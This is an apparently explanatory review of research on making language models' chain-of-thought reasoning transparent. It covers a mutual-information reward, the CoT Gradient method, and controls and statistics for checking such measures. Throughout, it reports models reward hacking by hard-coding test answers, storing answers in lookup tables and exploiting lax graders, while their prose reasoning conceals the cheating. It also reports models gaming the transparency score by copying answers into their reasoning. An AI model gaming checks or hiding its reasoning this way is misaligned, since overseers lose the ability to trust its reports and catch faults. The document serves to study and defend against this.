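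The score estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is not quite what a reader needs. Let Y be the property the reader cares about, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. If Y depends only on the prompt X and the output O, and Z is the reasoning, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

The transparency reward raises the total amount that the reasoning reveals about a program, but the reader needs to know whether the program cheats. Reasoning that revealed the program's variable names but not its cheating would raise the total without telling the reader that.

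Anwar and colleagues tested the reward on three tasks, each with a flaw that models could exploit. In the Python task, programs could pass two visible tests by hard-coding the answers. In the mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number. The third task, translating theorems into Lean, a formal language for proofs, rewarded any statement with valid syntax, even a trivial one. On the mathematics and Lean tasks, models with 7 billion parameters trained on the task reward alone learned to write genuine-looking reasoning and then give an output that exploited the flaw.

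The table shows coverage, a judge model's rating from 0 to 4 of how fully the reasoning sets out the route to the answer.

| Rewards | Python | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Task and monitor | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The same judge rated legibility at 3.9 or higher in all nine cases, including those where the reasoning concealed the exploit, so a legibility reward would have had almost nothing to correct. With the mutual-information reward, the model stopped cheating on the Python problems, never started cheating in mathematics, and cheated less often in Lean. The monitor also remained more accurate. But the gain in coverage depended on the task and was almost zero in mathematics.

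A model might also raise the score by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B on science questions under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, 3.8% of the reasoning traces contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55.1% when they told the model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and to 26.0% when they explained the scoring formula and how to exploit it.

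Anwar and colleagues conclude that gaming was rare, because a judge found an explicit attempt in only about 1% of responses and the average score changed little. But the figures are less reassuring. Under the ordinary prompt, the mutual-information estimate was 0.051, compared with 0.039 after training on the task reward alone. The prompt that produced the most copying raised the estimate to 0.064, roughly doubling the increase, while coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52. They did not train on the task reward alone with that prompt, so the prompt itself may have caused some of the copying.

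### Changing the update instead of the reward

The training methods in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* don't need a transparency score that a model could exploit. They leave the responses, rewards and advantages unchanged and alter only how the algorithm updates the parameters. In CoT Gradient, the most consistent of these methods, the model computes its output as usual, but only the positions of the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update. The aim is to improve the reasoning and its support for the answer, rather than strengthen the model's tendency to answer directly from the prompt.

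In the arithmetic experiment with hints that were right 75% of the time, CoT Gradient made the model mention the hint in its reasoning much more often than ordinary training did, and made it more accurate when the hint was wrong. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints and added wrong hints only in testing. The model trained with CoT Gradient was as accurate as the one trained ordinarily and followed wrong hints about as often. But when it followed a wrong hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time on the looser of two measures. Under ordinary training, that rate fell as training went on.

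A test on faulty programs shows the limits of this visibility. The models learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected answers in a lookup table, and they passed only about 32% of the hidden tests, regardless of method. The reasoning almost never revealed the table after ordinary training, but usually did after CoT Gradient. In the published example, though, the prose describes an ordinary bug fix, and the table appears only in a draft of the code inside the reasoning. A reader can catch the cheating by inspecting that draft, but the model's prose does not disclose it.

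### Checking the score

A test that removes or shortens the reasoning needs a content control, such as the neutral filler in *Why2Speak*. A designer could build this control into the reward by giving the bonus only when real reasoning preserves the decision better than filler does. The equivalent control for a consistency reward is a set of questions with misleading captions, where copying the text gives a consistent but wrong answer. For the mutual-information reward, the control is a count of how often the answer appears in the reasoning.

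Designers also need a held-out measure of transparency that tests something different from what training rewarded, and they need to validate it. CoT Gradient compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4% of the time and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model 54.3%. Most of the proposed measures ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, as expected. One ranked the DeepSeek model higher, and the difference was statistically significant. That measure sounds like a direct test of faithfulness, since it tracked how much the answer probabilities changed when the model could no longer read its reasoning.

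Comparing two rewards takes repeated training runs, because testing one trained model on more questions does not show how much results vary between runs. In *Why2Speak*, the average difference between the two rewards was 0.056, about the size of its standard error. If the spread among the paper's six runs is typical, detecting a difference that small with 80% probability would take more than 20 runs per reward. Each run took two to three hours, so this is feasible for a small model but would be very expensive for a large one.
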